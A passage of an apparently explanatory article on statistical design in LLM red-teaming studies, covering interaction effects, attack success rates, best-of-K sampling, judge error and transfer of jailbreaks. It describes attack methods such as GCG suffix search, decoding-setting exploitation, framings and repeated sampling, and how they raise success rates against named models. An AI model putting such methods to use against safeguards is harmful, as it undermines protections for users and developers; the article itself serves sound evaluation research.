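# Interaction Effects and Experimental Design in Red-Teaming Studies

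## What is an interaction effect in a red-teaming study?

Red teaming means testing an AI model by trying to make it behave in ways its developer forbids. With a language model, this mostly means writing prompts. A tester asks for something the model should refuse, then varies the wording or context to see whether the model complies. Much of this work is exploratory, and one striking failure is a useful result. But researchers increasingly use red teaming to produce numbers, mainly the attack success rate (ASR), which is the share of harmful requests for which an attack succeeds. They compare these rates to argue that one model is safer than another, or that one attack is stronger.

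A single rate per model or per attack averages over many conditions, and it represents them well only if the results are similar across them. A role-play prompt might work on one model but hardly at all on another. When the effect of one factor depends on another, statisticians say that the two interact. Epidemiologists and psychologists have argued for decades about how to measure and interpret interactions, and red-teaming researchers can borrow most of the tools.

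### How a study runs

A study starts with a list of base requests, which are harmful requests stated without disguise. Each one falls into a harm category, such as fraud, weapons or hate speech. The researchers then apply a jailbreak, which is a prompt, or a change to a prompt, meant to get a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse. Some jailbreaks alter the surface of the text, such as by encoding it. Others add a context, called the framing, such as a role, a story or a stated purpose. The researchers send the result to a target model and collect its response. A judge, which may be a person, a program or another model, decides whether the response counts as a success.

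*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets these steps out formally and notes that the name "attack success rate" is slightly misleading, because the rate is the share of goals reached, with each base request counted as one goal. A study may make many attempts at one request and still count it once, and the counting rules differ between studies. The paper also distinguishes the measured rate from its estimand, the quantity in the wider population that the rate is meant to estimate. Here the estimand is roughly the chance that the attack succeeds on a request drawn from all the requests the researchers care about, not just the fifty or two hundred on the list.

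In a recent example from the industry consortium MLCommons, *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), Maple, Yucel and colleagues sent 264 base requests, 24 in each of 11 harm categories, to eight open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download), including DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi K2.6 and GPT-OSS 120B. They sent the requests first unaltered and then with jailbreaks applied, and an ensemble of judge models classified the responses as safe or unsafe. The share classified as unsafe rose from 11.08% without jailbreaks to 18.65% with them, an increase of 7.57 percentage points. These levels are rough, because on a set of responses labelled by humans, the judges flagged 37.9% of the safe ones as unsafe and missed 16.4% of the unsafe ones.

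### Factors, levels and cells

A factor is something the experimenter varies. A level is one of its settings, and a cell is one combination of levels. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) has two main factors: the jailbreak method, with eight levels, and the target model, with three (Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B). Every method is tested on every model, so the design is crossed and has 24 cells. Every cell also uses the same 50 requests, so a difference between two cells can't be due to one having easier requests.

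A study can detect an interaction only if it crosses methods with models. If a team tried one method only on Llama 2 and another only on Vicuna, any gap between the two rates could come from the method, the model or the pairing, and no later analysis could separate these causes.

A crossed design lets the researchers estimate two kinds of effect. A main effect is the change in outcome when one factor changes, averaged over the levels of the others. An interaction effect is how much the effect of one factor changes with the level of another.

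### A two-by-two example

The following numbers are invented. Two models, A and B, each receive the same requests twice, once in plain form and once inside a framing.

| | Plain request | With framing | Rise | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10% | 50% | 40 points | 30% |
| Model B | 30% | 40% | 10 points | 35% |
| Average | 20% | 45% | 25 points | |

The main effect of framing is 25 points, the average of 40 and 10. Neither model rises by 25 points, or by anything near it. The interaction is the difference between the two rises, 40 − 10 = 30 points. Reading the table down the columns gives the same figure: B's rate is 20 points above A's on plain requests and 10 points below it with framing, a swing of 30. (Some textbooks on factorial experiments halve this number and would call the interaction 15 points.)

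Model A looks safer than model B on average, at 30% against 35%, but it is worse with framing, at 50% against 40%. The 5-point gap between the averages depends partly on the mix of prompts in the test. The experimenters counted plain and framed requests equally, probably without thinking about it. If two-thirds of the harmful prompts a model receives in use carry the framing, A and B tie at 36.7%. If the share is higher, B is safer.

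*Same Model, Different Weakness* (2026) examines several models with prompts in different languages and modalities (text alone, or text with images). Its analysis includes a three-way interaction of model, modality and language. A three-way interaction is how much a two-way interaction changes with the level of a third factor. The analysis uses mixed models, which are regressions that treat some factors, such as individual prompts, as random samples from a larger population.

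Coefficients in such regressions are easy to misread because they depend on the reference level, the setting against which the software compares all the others. *Same Model, Different Weakness* uses Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the reference model and US English as the reference language. When a regression of this kind includes an interaction, the coefficient on a single factor gives its effect at the reference level of the other factor, not its average effect. In the invented table, the coefficient for framing would be 40 points with A as the reference and 10 points with B, and many papers would call either one "the main effect".

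### Changes of size and changes of direction

Framing raises the success rate on both invented models, but by different amounts, and this reverses which model has the higher rate. Statisticians call such a reversal a qualitative or crossover interaction, and it matters for decisions in a way that a difference in size may not. In *A Tutorial on Interaction*, VanderWeele and Knol (2014) describe a trial of two breast cancer therapies in which patients under 50 with low progesterone receptor levels did better without the drug tamoxifen, and all other groups did better with it. If a treatment helps everyone, but some more than others, a hospital with enough of it can treat everyone, but if it harms one group, the hospital has to know which. Someone choosing between models A and B likewise has to know how attacks will be framed, because the better choice depends on it.

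Related reversals appear in real red-teaming data. In the MLCommons results, Gemma 4 31B Instruct, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6 gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than to the plain requests. The three models in the smaller size class got worse under attack by about 21 points on average. The average over all eight models was 7.57 points, so the five larger models must have averaged close to zero, and the overall average describes neither group well. The three reversals do not necessarily reflect safer behaviour. Maple and colleagues suggest that a model may have recognised the jailbreak or failed to decode the altered prompt, or that the judges may have misread its responses, and their data cannot separate these explanations.

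An interaction between framing and model also doesn't show, on its own, why the framing effect differs between models. The experimenter decides which prompts get the framing, so within one model the rise is an effect of the framing. But the experimenter doesn't assign the models' properties, and model A differs from model B in size, training data, safety training and much else. VanderWeele and Knol give the example of a drug whose effect varies with hair colour. The variation may be real and useful for deciding whom to treat, but dyeing a patient's hair would not change how the drug works, because hair colour only stands in for some genetic difference. Similarly, it is useful to know that a framing effect differs between two models, but the difference doesn't show which property of the models to change. Harm categories have the same problem, since requests about weapons may also be longer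 or more technically worded than requests about hate speech.

### The same data on another scale

So far every effect has been a difference in percentage points, but many analyses use log-odds instead. The odds of success are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure, and the log-odds are the logarithm of that ratio. Logistic regression, the usual method for yes-or-no outcomes, works on this scale. Whether there is an interaction can depend on which scale is used.

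Take two more invented models. Framing multiplies the odds of success by 4 on both of them.

- Model C complies with 2% of plain requests. Its odds are 2/98, or 0.0204. Four times that is 0.0816, and converting back to a probability gives 0.0816/1.0816, or 7.5%.
- Model D complies with 50% of plain requests. Its odds are 1. Four times that is 4, which is a probability of 80%.

Two correct calculations can give different interactions because they use different scales. In log-odds, both models rise by the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39, so the interaction is exactly zero. In percentage points, C rises by 5.5 and D by 30, so the interaction is 24.5 points.

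In *On interpretation of interactions* (1978), the psychologist Geoffrey Loftus argued that a response probability is interesting only for what it reflects about an underlying quantity that the researcher cannot observe, such as the strength of a memory. To draw a conclusion about that quantity, the researcher has to specify how it maps onto the probability. If the mapping is curved, two factors whose effects on the quantity simply add together can appear to interact when the researcher measures the probability. The same argument applies to red-teaming if the underlying quantity is a model's tendency to comply.

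Even the sign of an interaction can depend on the scale. In lung cancer data that VanderWeele and Knol use, the risk was 0.11% for people with neither smoking nor asbestos exposure, 0.67% with asbestos alone, 0.95% with smoking alone and 4.50% with both. In percentage points, the two together raised the risk by 2.99 points more than the sum of their separate effects. In ratios, they raised it 41-fold, less than the roughly 52-fold increase that multiplying their separate effects would give. VanderWeele and Knol add that, in general, two factors that both affect an outcome must interact on at least one of these scales. Claiming that "framing and model interact" without naming a scale therefore adds little to the claim that both affect the outcome.

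Two harm categories in the MLCommons data illustrate this. Under attack, unsafe responses rose from 1.56% to 16.67% for violent crimes and from 3.65% to 17.85% for indiscriminate weapons. The rises in percentage points were nearly the same, at 15.1 and 14.2, but the odds rose 12.6-fold and 5.7-fold. The odds comparison calls for caution because the starting rates correspond to only three and seven unsafe responses, out of 192 responses per category without an attack (24 requests to each of eight models). If the judges had classified a handful of responses differently, the odds ratios would change a great deal and the differences in points hardly at all.

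*Additive and multiplicative probabilistic models of infant looking times* explains that stretching the scale can remove any interaction except a crossover, in which the lines on the graph cross, because stretching never changes which of two values is larger. The reversal between models A and B therefore holds in points, in odds and on any other scale that keeps the order of the rates.

The 5-point gap between their averages is not robust. *Buy three but get only two* argues that the smallest of the three effects in a two-by-two table is always uninterpretable, and in the invented table the smallest is this gap, the main effect of model. Squaring the four rates reverses it. If all requests were equally vulnerable, a squared rate would be the chance that an attack works twice in a row. After squaring, model A averages 13% and model B 12.5%, which makes A the less safe of the two.

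### Floors and ceilings

A success rate cannot go below 0% or above 100%. If a model already complies with 90% of plain requests, a different framing can add at most 10 percentage points. This is a ceiling effect, and a floor effect is the same problem near 0%. Šimkovic and Träuble (2019), in *Robustness of statistical methods when measure is affected by ceiling and/or floor effect*, describe a "bunching" of scores near the limit, where the measure stops responding to changes in what it is supposed to measure. When they simulated two-by-two experiments, floor and ceiling effects kept standard tests from detecting both main effects and interactions.

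The limits of a percentage scale can also create an apparent interaction where none exists. A framing that affects every model equally will seem to have a large effect on a model that starts at 40% and a small effect on one that starts at 95%, because the second can rise by at most 5 points. Log-odds correct for this in principle, since they have no upper or lower limit, but they can't make up for data the experiment didn't collect. Suppose an attack raises a model's true rate from 0.1% to 1%, about a tenfold rise in the odds. A test of 50 requests will still produce no successes about 60% of the time, and a success rate of zero has no finite log-odds. Such a study has almost no statistical power, which is the probability of detecting an effect of a given size if it exists.

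A ceiling cannot push a rate down, so it does not explain why the rate for sexual content fell under attack, from 20.31% to 17.67%. Sexual content started highest and was the only category where the rate fell. Maple and colleagues note that harm categories with high starting rates have "less room to move", but a rate of 20% has 80 points of room above it. If something is holding the rates under attack to roughly 15–23% in every category, the more likely cause is the attacks themselves, some of which may garble the request for some of the models.

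The judge can also limit the measured rates. Chouldechova and colleagues show that the expected ASR is the true success rate times the share of real successes the judge catches, plus the true failure rate times the share of failures it wrongly counts as successes. If a judge catches 90% of real successes and wrongly counts 10% of failures as successes, its measured rates can only run from 10% to 90%, and the 30-point interaction between models A and B would shrink to 24 points. This assumes that the judge's error rates are the same for every model and framing. If it errs more often on one model's framed responses than on another's, it can create an interaction even when there is no real one.

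### Which scale for which question

For questions about risk, it is fairly settled that interactions should be measured in percentage points. Suppose a company can add a filter against framing to only one of its models, C or D, and both receive equal numbers of harmful prompts. If the filter undoes the framing completely, it prevents 30 harmful responses per hundred framed prompts on D and between five and six on C. The odds ratio is 4 for both models, so it does not show this difference. Comparing ratios can even lead to the wrong choice. VanderWeele and Knol imagine a drug that raises the cure rate from 2% to 5% in one group of patients and from 4% to 9% in another. The ratio is better in the first group (2.5 against 2.25), yet a hundred doses cure three extra people there and five in the second. *Choosing Statistical Models to Assess Biological Interaction as a Departure from Additivity*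 (Thompson and Zhao, 2020) quotes the 2007 STROBE statement, a reporting guideline for epidemiology, which describes a consensus in favour of absolute risks for public health and clinical decisions.

Questions about causes are harder. The argument for log-odds assumes that each model has some underlying tendency to comply and that the framing pushes on that tendency. The researcher wants to know whether the push is equally strong on both models, whatever rate each started from. Log-odds measure this if the tendency maps onto probability along the logistic curve. Loftus's objection applies here too, because red-teaming researchers have no strong independent reason to believe in that particular curve. Medicine provides some indirect support for log-odds. VanderWeele and Knol cite a survey of 125 meta-analyses in which the effect varied detectably between trials in 47% of cases when measured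 as a risk difference and in 35% when measured as an odds ratio, though they warn that part of the gap may come from differences in statistical power.

Epidemiologists also don't agree that causal questions belong on a ratio scale. Whitcomb and Naimi (2023) report that recent work favours the additive scale for causal reasons too. The same argument applies to a study that combines two framings. Suppose each request either succeeds or fails reliably, and neither framing ever turns a success into a failure. If no request needs both framings, every request that succeeds under the pair would also succeed under at least one of them alone. The rate for the pair can then be at most the sum of the two separate rates minus the rate for plain requests, which the sum counts twice. A higher rate means that some requests succeeded only because the framings were combined. Differences in percentage points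 can reveal this, but log-odds cannot do so directly. The assumption that each request succeeds or fails reliably fits less well when language models sample their responses at random.

So log-odds are the better default for testing whether a framing affects different models equally, and percentage points are better for estimating how much harm results or testing whether two framings are jointly necessary. VanderWeele and Knol recommend reporting both and prefer tables that give the rate in every cell, so that readers can calculate either one.

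## When can two attack success rates be compared?

Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions for comparing attack success rates (ASRs). The quantities being estimated, or estimands, must be comparable, which they call conceptual coherence, and each ASR must be a valid measurement of its estimand.

They use a clinical trial as an analogy. Suppose 65% of patients survive on a new treatment and 40% on the standard one. If the 65% counts patients alive after two years and the 40% counts patients alive after three, the gap doesn't show that the new treatment is better, however many patients took part. Measurement can fail even when the estimands match, for example if one hospital loses touch with its sickest patients and records them as alive.

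To define an estimand in red teaming, researchers have to state what counts as a success, which population of requests they care about, and what conditions the attacker works under, including the number of attempts. Many researchers don't state these things. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed the literature and often found that attack success rate was defined ambiguously and that the published code left out its calculation.

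### One response against the best of 392

Their main case study is a 2023 comparison by Huang and colleagues of two attacks on Llama 2 13B Chat. Huang's team reported an ASR of 0.31 for Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) and 0.89 for their own method, Generation Exploitation, and concluded that their method was more effective.

GCG searches automatically for text to append to a request. Huang's team ran the search for 500 steps on each request, sent the final version to the model and judged a single response. Generation Exploitation leaves the request unchanged and varies the decoding settings, which control how the model picks each word. The team tried 49 settings and sampled eight responses with each, for 392 responses per request. A scoring model picked the most promising response, and the team judged that one.

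The 0.31 therefore estimates how often one response succeeds, while the 0.89 estimates, roughly, how often at least one of 392 does. Suppose that each response to a request succeeds independently with probability p. All K responses fail with probability (1 − p)^K, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. If p is 0.01 and K is 392, then 0.99^392 is about 0.02, and the attack counts as a success with probability of about 0.98.

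| Chance per response | Best of 10 | Best of 50 | Best of 392 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 32.4% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 39.5% | 98.1% |
| 10% | 65.1% | 99.5% | over 99.9% |

GCG produces a new version of the request at each of its 500 steps. For a fairer comparison, Chouldechova and colleagues suggest counting GCG as successful if any of 392 of these versions works.

The right counting rule depends on the threat model. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* that the rate over many attempts is more realistic because attackers can automate thousands of tries. That holds for a model running on the attacker's own computer, but it is less clear for a commercial service that suspends accounts after a few harmful requests. To compare two attacks, researchers need to use the same rule for both.

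### The same average, a different best-of-K rate

The formula applies to one request at a time, and using a list's average success rate in it can give a badly wrong answer. For example, two hypothetical attacks could both succeed on 20% of single responses. With the first, each response has a 20% chance of success, whatever the request, so the best-of-49 rate is almost 100%. The second always works on a fifth of the requests and never on the rest, so its best-of-49 rate is still 20%.

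Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the Generation Exploitation experiment with the same 100 requests. They sampled 49 responses with every decoding setting, including two temperatures higher than Huang's team had tried. (Temperature controls how random the choice of words is.) On Llama 2 13B Chat, the single-response ASR stayed near 0.2 except at the highest temperatures, while the best-of-49 ASR rose with temperature. Raising the temperature made success less likely for many requests, but it moved others from practically no chance of success to a small one, which was often enough for at least one success in 49 attempts.

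So for this model, most of the apparent advantage of the unusual settings came from the counting rule. The result holds less well for the smaller Llama 2 7B Chat, where the single-response rate rose more clearly with temperature, so the effect of a decoding setting can depend on the model.

Unaltered requests are also a hard baseline to beat when they are sampled repeatedly. In 2024, Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreaks on eight models, allowing each jailbreak about 50 attempts per request but the unaltered requests only one. Chouldechova and colleagues later sampled 50 responses to each of the 160 unaltered requests from Llama 2 7B Chat at a temperature of 2.0. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. The best jailbreak in the original study reached 88% on that model, and most of the others stayed below 60%. The two teams used different judges, so the 5-point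 gap between this result and the best jailbreak means little, but the gap to most of the others is large.

Some of that 83% may be false positives. Text sampled at a very high temperature is often incoherent, and *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* leaves open whether the extra successes from repeated sampling reveal compliance that the model usually suppresses or are garbled responses that the judge wrongly counts as successes.

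Feng and colleagues model the spread of p across requests directly. They assume that it follows a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves on the range from 0 to 1 with two parameters, here called a and b. Averaging the formula over this distribution gives, for large K,

ASR(K) ≈ 1 − C · K^(−a),

where C is a constant that depends on a and b. The parameter a reflects how many requests have a success probability close to zero. When a is small there are many such requests, and extra attempts help only slowly. In one of their simulations a is 0.4 and b is 4. The average chance per response is then 9%, and the formula gives about 73% for a hundred attempts and 89% for a thousand. If every request had the same 9% chance, a hundred attempts would break practically all of them. Using 100 attempts per request, the method predicted real ASRs at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage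 points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler baseline.

The same team found that one attack on GPT-4.1 mini had a lower ASR than another on a single attempt but a higher ASR by 15 attempts. In the previous section's terms, this is a crossover interaction between the attack and the attempt budget. A claim that one of these attacks is stronger must therefore specify the number of attempts.

### Two runs of the same attack

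Even with a fixed counting rule, running the same study twice can give different rates. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested several models, including Qwen 2.5, running each prompt under five random seeds. At a temperature of 1.0, 12–24% of prompts flipped between refusal and compliance, depending on the model. At a temperature of zero, where the model should always pick its most probable next word, 5–12% still flipped. Rounding differences in the hardware probably cause some of these flips, and the judge causes others. Of Qwen 2.5's 81 flips at temperature zero, at least nine came from the judge alone.

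Commercial models can also vary their responses to the same prompt at temperature zero. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) sent 20 harmless prompts ten times each to two Claude models at that setting. Pairs of responses matched exactly 98.5% of the time for Haiku 4.5 but only 58.5% of the time for Sonnet 4.6. Responses with different wording may still receive the same verdict, but the verdict on a borderline request can change from one run to the next.

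The main experiment by Monteuuis and colleagues separates randomness in the attack from randomness in the judge. They ran four automated attacks on five open-weight models, the largest being Llama 3.1 70B, with five seeds per attack and two versions of Llama Guard 3 as judges. Changing the attack's seed shifted the attack success rate by up to 20 points in most configurations. In one configuration it shifted by 50 points, but that test had only ten prompts, so each prompt accounted for 10 points.

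They then collected ten verdicts from the judge instead of one and counted a success only if all ten were "harmful". The ASR fell by 12 to 24 points. With the judge's temperature set to zero it didn't fall at all, so the whole drop came from inconsistency in the judge's verdicts. For one attack, the rate under the ten-verdict rule was 86% at temperature zero and 32% at 1.0. Many papers don't report this setting. The order of the attacks stayed mostly the same, which is some reassurance for studies that only rank attacks.

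With ten verdicts, a study can count an attack as successful if at least one verdict goes the attacker's way, or only if all ten do. If each verdict has an independent 50% chance of going the attacker's way, the success rate is 99.9% under the first rule and 0.1% under the second, compared with 50% for a single verdict. A paper could call any of these numbers the attack success rate.

### Harmful requests that are harmless

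Measurement also fails when the list of requests doesn't represent the population of requests the researchers want to study. Chouldechova and colleagues became suspicious of the list used by Chu and colleagues because models complied with so many of the unaltered requests. Compliance rates ranged from 31% for Llama 2 7B Chat to 52% for Vicuna 7B, and reached 80–94% in some harm categories.

Many of these requests are innocuous. One in the adult content category asks how paid subscriptions to adult websites work. The political category has ten requests, and Chouldechova and colleagues checked each against the OpenAI policy that probably applied at the time. Complying would clearly break the policy for one request, be borderline for seven and be clearly acceptable for two. Several only ask whether the model could do something, and answering "yes" is not forbidden. Chu and colleagues had reported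 an ASR above 80% for this category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and had taken it as evidence that jailbreaks get around OpenAI's ban on political activities.

Harmless requests also distort the estimated effect of a jailbreak. In the earlier example, framing raises the rate for the invented model A from 10% to 50%. If 30% of the list is harmless and the model always answers those requests, with or without the framing, the measured rate goes from 37% to 65%, a rise of 28 points instead of 40. If one harm category contains more harmless requests than another, the framing will appear to work less well there, and the study will report an interaction caused by the makeup of the list.

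### How a judge creates a difference

A judge's missed successes lower the ASR, and its false alarms raise it. To put the relation from the previous section into symbols, let α be the true success rate, TPR (the true positive rate) the share of real successes that the judge counts, and FPR (the false positive rate) the share of failures that it wrongly counts. Real successes then contribute TPR · α to the measured rate and failures contribute FPR · (1 − α), so

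expected ASR = TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models both have a true attack success rate of 0.5 and the judge is right 80% of the time on each, yet the measured rates are 0.46 and 0.60. These figures imply that on the first model the judge catches 76% of real successes and wrongly counts 16% of failures as successes, which gives 0.38 + 0.08 = 0.46. On the second it catches 90% and wrongly counts 30%, which gives 0.45 + 0.15 = 0.60. Reporting that a judge is "80% accurate on every model" therefore does not rule out a 14-point gap caused by judge error.

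A judge's errors can create a false interaction between model and framing. Suppose framing raises the true attack success rate from 20% to 40% on two models, E and F, and the judge catches 90% of real successes in every condition. It also counts 10% of failures as successes, except on model F's framed responses, where it counts 30%. Model E's measured rate then rises from 26% to 42%, and model F's from 26% to 54%. The measured rises are 16 and 28 points, an interaction of 12 points, even though the true rates are the same for both models.

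There is good evidence that judges err unevenly across models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite 2024 work by Andriushchenko and colleagues, who noticed that their judges often mistook Claude 2.1's unusual way of responding safely for compliance. The same authors scored one jailbreak on two other Claude models with two judges. Claude Haiku's ASR was 24% under a rule-based judge and 64% under a ChatGPT judge, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's was 40% and 36%, so changing the judge reversed which model looked safer.

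*A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) tested judges against human labels on a larger scale. The researchers ran five attacks on four open-weight models, from Gemma 3 1B to Qwen 3 32B, using 100 requests. People then labelled about 6,600 responses that an automatic judge had flagged as harmful, and agreed with the judge on only 1,437 (22%). The researchers also gave four widely used judges a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, on which guessing would score 50%. One judge was right 45% of the time on Llama 3.1 8B's responses to plain requests and 58% of the time on those of a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. The pattern across models was different for other attacks, so the judge's accuracy depended on the pairing of attack and model.

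The paper's title is too pessimistic about how judges perform in ordinary use. One judge had already marked every response in the labelled sample as a successful attack, so the sample left out the plain refusals that make up most of a typical study and that any judge can classify. But the results do show that judges are unreliable on the responses that determine an attack's score.

Judge errors are especially damaging when the attacker gets many attempts, because the best-of-K formula works on false positives too. Suppose a model refuses every time, and the judge wrongly counts 1% of its refusals as successes. If those errors are independent and any flagged response counts, the ASR at 392 attempts is 98%. Schwinn and colleagues tested Best-of-N, an attack that sends many randomly altered copies of a request, with up to 10,000 tries. In one comparison it had the highest ASR of all the attacks.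 After they multiplied each rate by the share of flagged responses that people confirmed as harmful, it had the lowest. (This correction removes false positives but cannot restore successes that the judge missed, because nobody labelled the unflagged responses.)

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* reports a similar drop without any jailbreak. When the experimenters repeated unaltered requests, the ASR was 100% under a check that looks for refusal phrases and 50% under a judge model, Qwen3. The phrase check counts anything that isn't a recognisable refusal as a success, including nonsense. Changing the evaluation procedure alone moved one family of attacks from the top of the ranking to the bottom.

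### Rewording the judge's instructions

Two teams that use the same judge model may measure attack success differently, because each writes its own instructions for the judge. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) tested this with a factorial design. The two factors were whether the judge breaks the response into separate claims or assesses it as a whole, and whether the instructions give the judge an expert persona. Zhang wrote three wordings for each of the four combinations, making 12 judge prompts that share one definition of harm.

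Six models each gave one response to 400 plain requests from HarmBench, a standard red-teaming benchmark. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then judged the same stored responses under each of 12 judge prompts, so any change in the harmful rate came from the judging. The share of DeepSeek V3's responses judged harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Wording alone accounted for most of that range, since rewording the instructions while keeping the structure and persona fixed moved the rate by up to 20.1 points.

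The two judge prompts that gave DeepSeek V3 its lowest and highest rates gave GPT-4.1 rates of 3.2% and 5.2%. The change in prompt therefore raised DeepSeek V3's rate by about 22 points more than GPT-4.1's, which is an interaction between judge prompt and target model. The odds rose 3.9-fold for DeepSeek V3 and 1.7-fold for GPT-4.1, so a floor effect of the percentage scale doesn't fully explain the interaction. Assessing responses as a whole raised the average rate for five models but lowered MiniMax M2's from around 2–3% to below 0.5%.

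DeepSeek V3 looked least safe under every judge prompt, but the middle of the ranking changed. GLM-5 had a higher harmful rate than Claude Sonnet 4.6 under some prompts and a lower one under others. A large difference in safety will usually remain when the judge prompt changes, but a difference of a few points may not.

The size of the problem also depends on the subject of the requests. Across the 12 prompts, the rate for copyright requests varied by 39.6 points, while no other category varied by more than 5.4. Copyright requests make up a quarter of HarmBench, so they probably account for most of the overall variation. Judges may disagree on these requests because people do too, for instance about whether a close paraphrase of a protected text is harmful. Rates might vary much less on a benchmark without contested categories. Zhang had no human labels, so the study shows that the 12 prompts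 give different results but not which prompt is most accurate.

### How much of the variation comes from the judge?

Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, measures how much of the uncertainty in an average safety score comes from the judge. Messing sent 36 prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark from MLCommons, to four models: GPT-5.1, Grok 4.1 Fast, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek Chat v3.1. Three judge models scored the responses repeatedly under several wordings of the instructions. Messing then split the uncertainty in the average score into its sources.

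Differences between judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance. Another 16.7% came from the item-by-judge interaction, or how much the disagreement between judges varies from one response to the next. The wording of the judge's instructions had almost no effect on average, but its interaction with the judge accounted for 12.4%. This fits Zhang's result if a wording that makes one judge stricter makes another more lenient. The three judge-related shares add up to 73%, and dropping any one judge left the total between 68% and 83%.

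Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026) seem to find the opposite in *When No Benchmark Exists*. In their tests, an auditor model converses with the target model, and a judge then grades the transcript for severity. They measured each factor's contribution by partial η², the variation due to that factor divided by the sum of that variation and the unexplained variation. Partial η² was 0.52 for the target model, 0.28 for the auditor and 0.25 for the judge.

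Much of the disagreement comes from which models each team tested. Gautam and colleagues used three sizes of Qwen3.5, each in a normal version and a version with its ability to refuse removed. Almost any judge will score these two versions very differently. Messing tested four commercial models, all with safety training, and 94% of the responses were safe, which left little variation for differences between models to explain. Messing also treated each pair of prompt and response as one item, so the target model wasn't a separate factor.

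The share of variance that comes from judges depends on how much the models differ. Suppose one judge overstates every model's attack success rate by 3 points and another understates it by 3, which gives a variance of 9 between judges. If four models have true rates of 8%, 10%, 12% and 14%, the variance between models is 5, and the judges account for 64% of the total. If the true rates are instead 10%, 12%, 70% and 80%, the variance between models is 1,037, and the same judge errors account for less than 1% of the total.

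Gautam and colleagues checked whether the stripped models had produced their result. Among the normal versions alone, the target model was still the largest factor, with a partial η² of 0.86, but the auditor rose to 0.73 and the judge to 0.69. Partial η² values don't have to add up to one, and all three can rise together when less variation is left unexplained. Dividing the variation due to the target by the variation due to the judge gives a fairer comparison between panels. From their figures, this ratio is about 3.3 for the mixed panel, 2.7 for the normal models and 5.1 for the stripped ones. The target model therefore dominates in every version of this experiment, though least among the models with their safety training intact. Those models range from 4 to 35 billion parameters, and the experiment has only eight scenarios, all in Norwegian, so it doesn't show that the target would dominate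 among closely matched frontier models.

Variance shares can also overstate the threat to a comparison. If a judge is equally harsh on every model, its harshness cancels when one model's score is subtracted from another's. Gautam and colleagues argue that much of their judge effect is of this kind, and that the auditor matters more because different auditors change the gaps between models. By the same reasoning, most of Messing's 43.8% would cancel in a comparison of two models scored by the same judges. The item-by-judge share, at 16.7%, is smaller but more worrying for anyone comparing models, because it may not cancel. An item in that study is one model's response to one prompt, so this share includes any tendency of a judge to be harsher on one model than on another.

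### Making rates comparable

The simplest remedy is to give every attack and the plain requests the same number of attempts. Suppose a model complies in 2% of its responses to plain requests and 4% when a framing is added, with the same rates for every request. With 50 attempts at each framed request and one at each plain request, the success rates are 87% and 2%, so the framing seems to add 85 points. With 50 attempts at both, the rates are 87% and 64%, so it adds 23 points. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend requiring any new jailbreak scored on its best attempt to beat this baseline of resampled plain requests.

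Since rankings can change with the budget, a curve of ASR against the number of attempts is better than a single point. Researchers who kept the verdict on every attempt can plot this curve without running more experiments, but a study that saved only the final yes or no for each request usually can't be corrected afterwards. The same number of attempts can also take different amounts of effort. A GCG attempt may follow hundreds of optimisation steps and needs access to the model's weights, while resampling needs neither, so studies should also report the compute and access each attack used.

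For the judge, Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting error rates separately for each target model and each attack. With those rates, the formula for the expected ASR can be turned around:

α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

For the two models, this gives (0.46 − 0.16)/0.60 and (0.60 − 0.30)/0.60, which both equal the true 0.5. The correction applies to single responses. Dividing by 0.60 also increases the random error in the ASR by two-thirds, and as a judge gets closer to guessing, the denominator approaches zero and the corrected rate becomes meaningless.

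The error rates must also come from the same kind of responses as the ASR. In the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark, the judges had a 37.9% false positive rate on the human-labelled set. At that rate, the expected ASR could never fall below 37.9%, yet the measured ASR on plain requests was 11.08%. The labelled set must have been harder to judge than the benchmark as a whole, so its error rates can't correct the benchmark's results. Usable error rates require human labels for a random sample from every cell, including responses that the judge did not flag. A design with 24 cells and 50 labels in each needs 1,200 labels, which many teams can afford, but this gives only rough error rates per cell.

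Using several judges reduces some errors. Messing estimates that three judges with three wordings each would cut the standard error of the AILuminate score by 49%, at nine times the cost of a single judge and wording. But averaging cannot remove a mistake that all the judges share, and Schwinn and colleagues found requests on which their judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong. Similarly, setting a judge's temperature to zero makes its verdicts repeatable but not more accurate.

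## Does an attack that works on one model work on another?

A jailbreak transfers if it works on a model other than the one it was found on. Most red-teaming studies test only a few models. If models and prompts interact strongly, the results partly reflect the particular models tested, though readers tend to treat them as facts about the attack or about a way of training models.

Comparing commercial models can't show where such an interaction comes from, because the models differ in too many ways. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) compares models that had the same data and safety training and differed only in the randomness of the training process.

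### 150 closely related models

Developers train a language model in two main stages. Pretraining produces a base model, which has learned to predict text from a very large collection. In post-training, the base model learns to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Both stages use random numbers, which the software generates from a starting value called a seed. In this study, the pretraining seed sets the model's initial weights and the order of its data, while the post-training seed sets only the order of the training examples.

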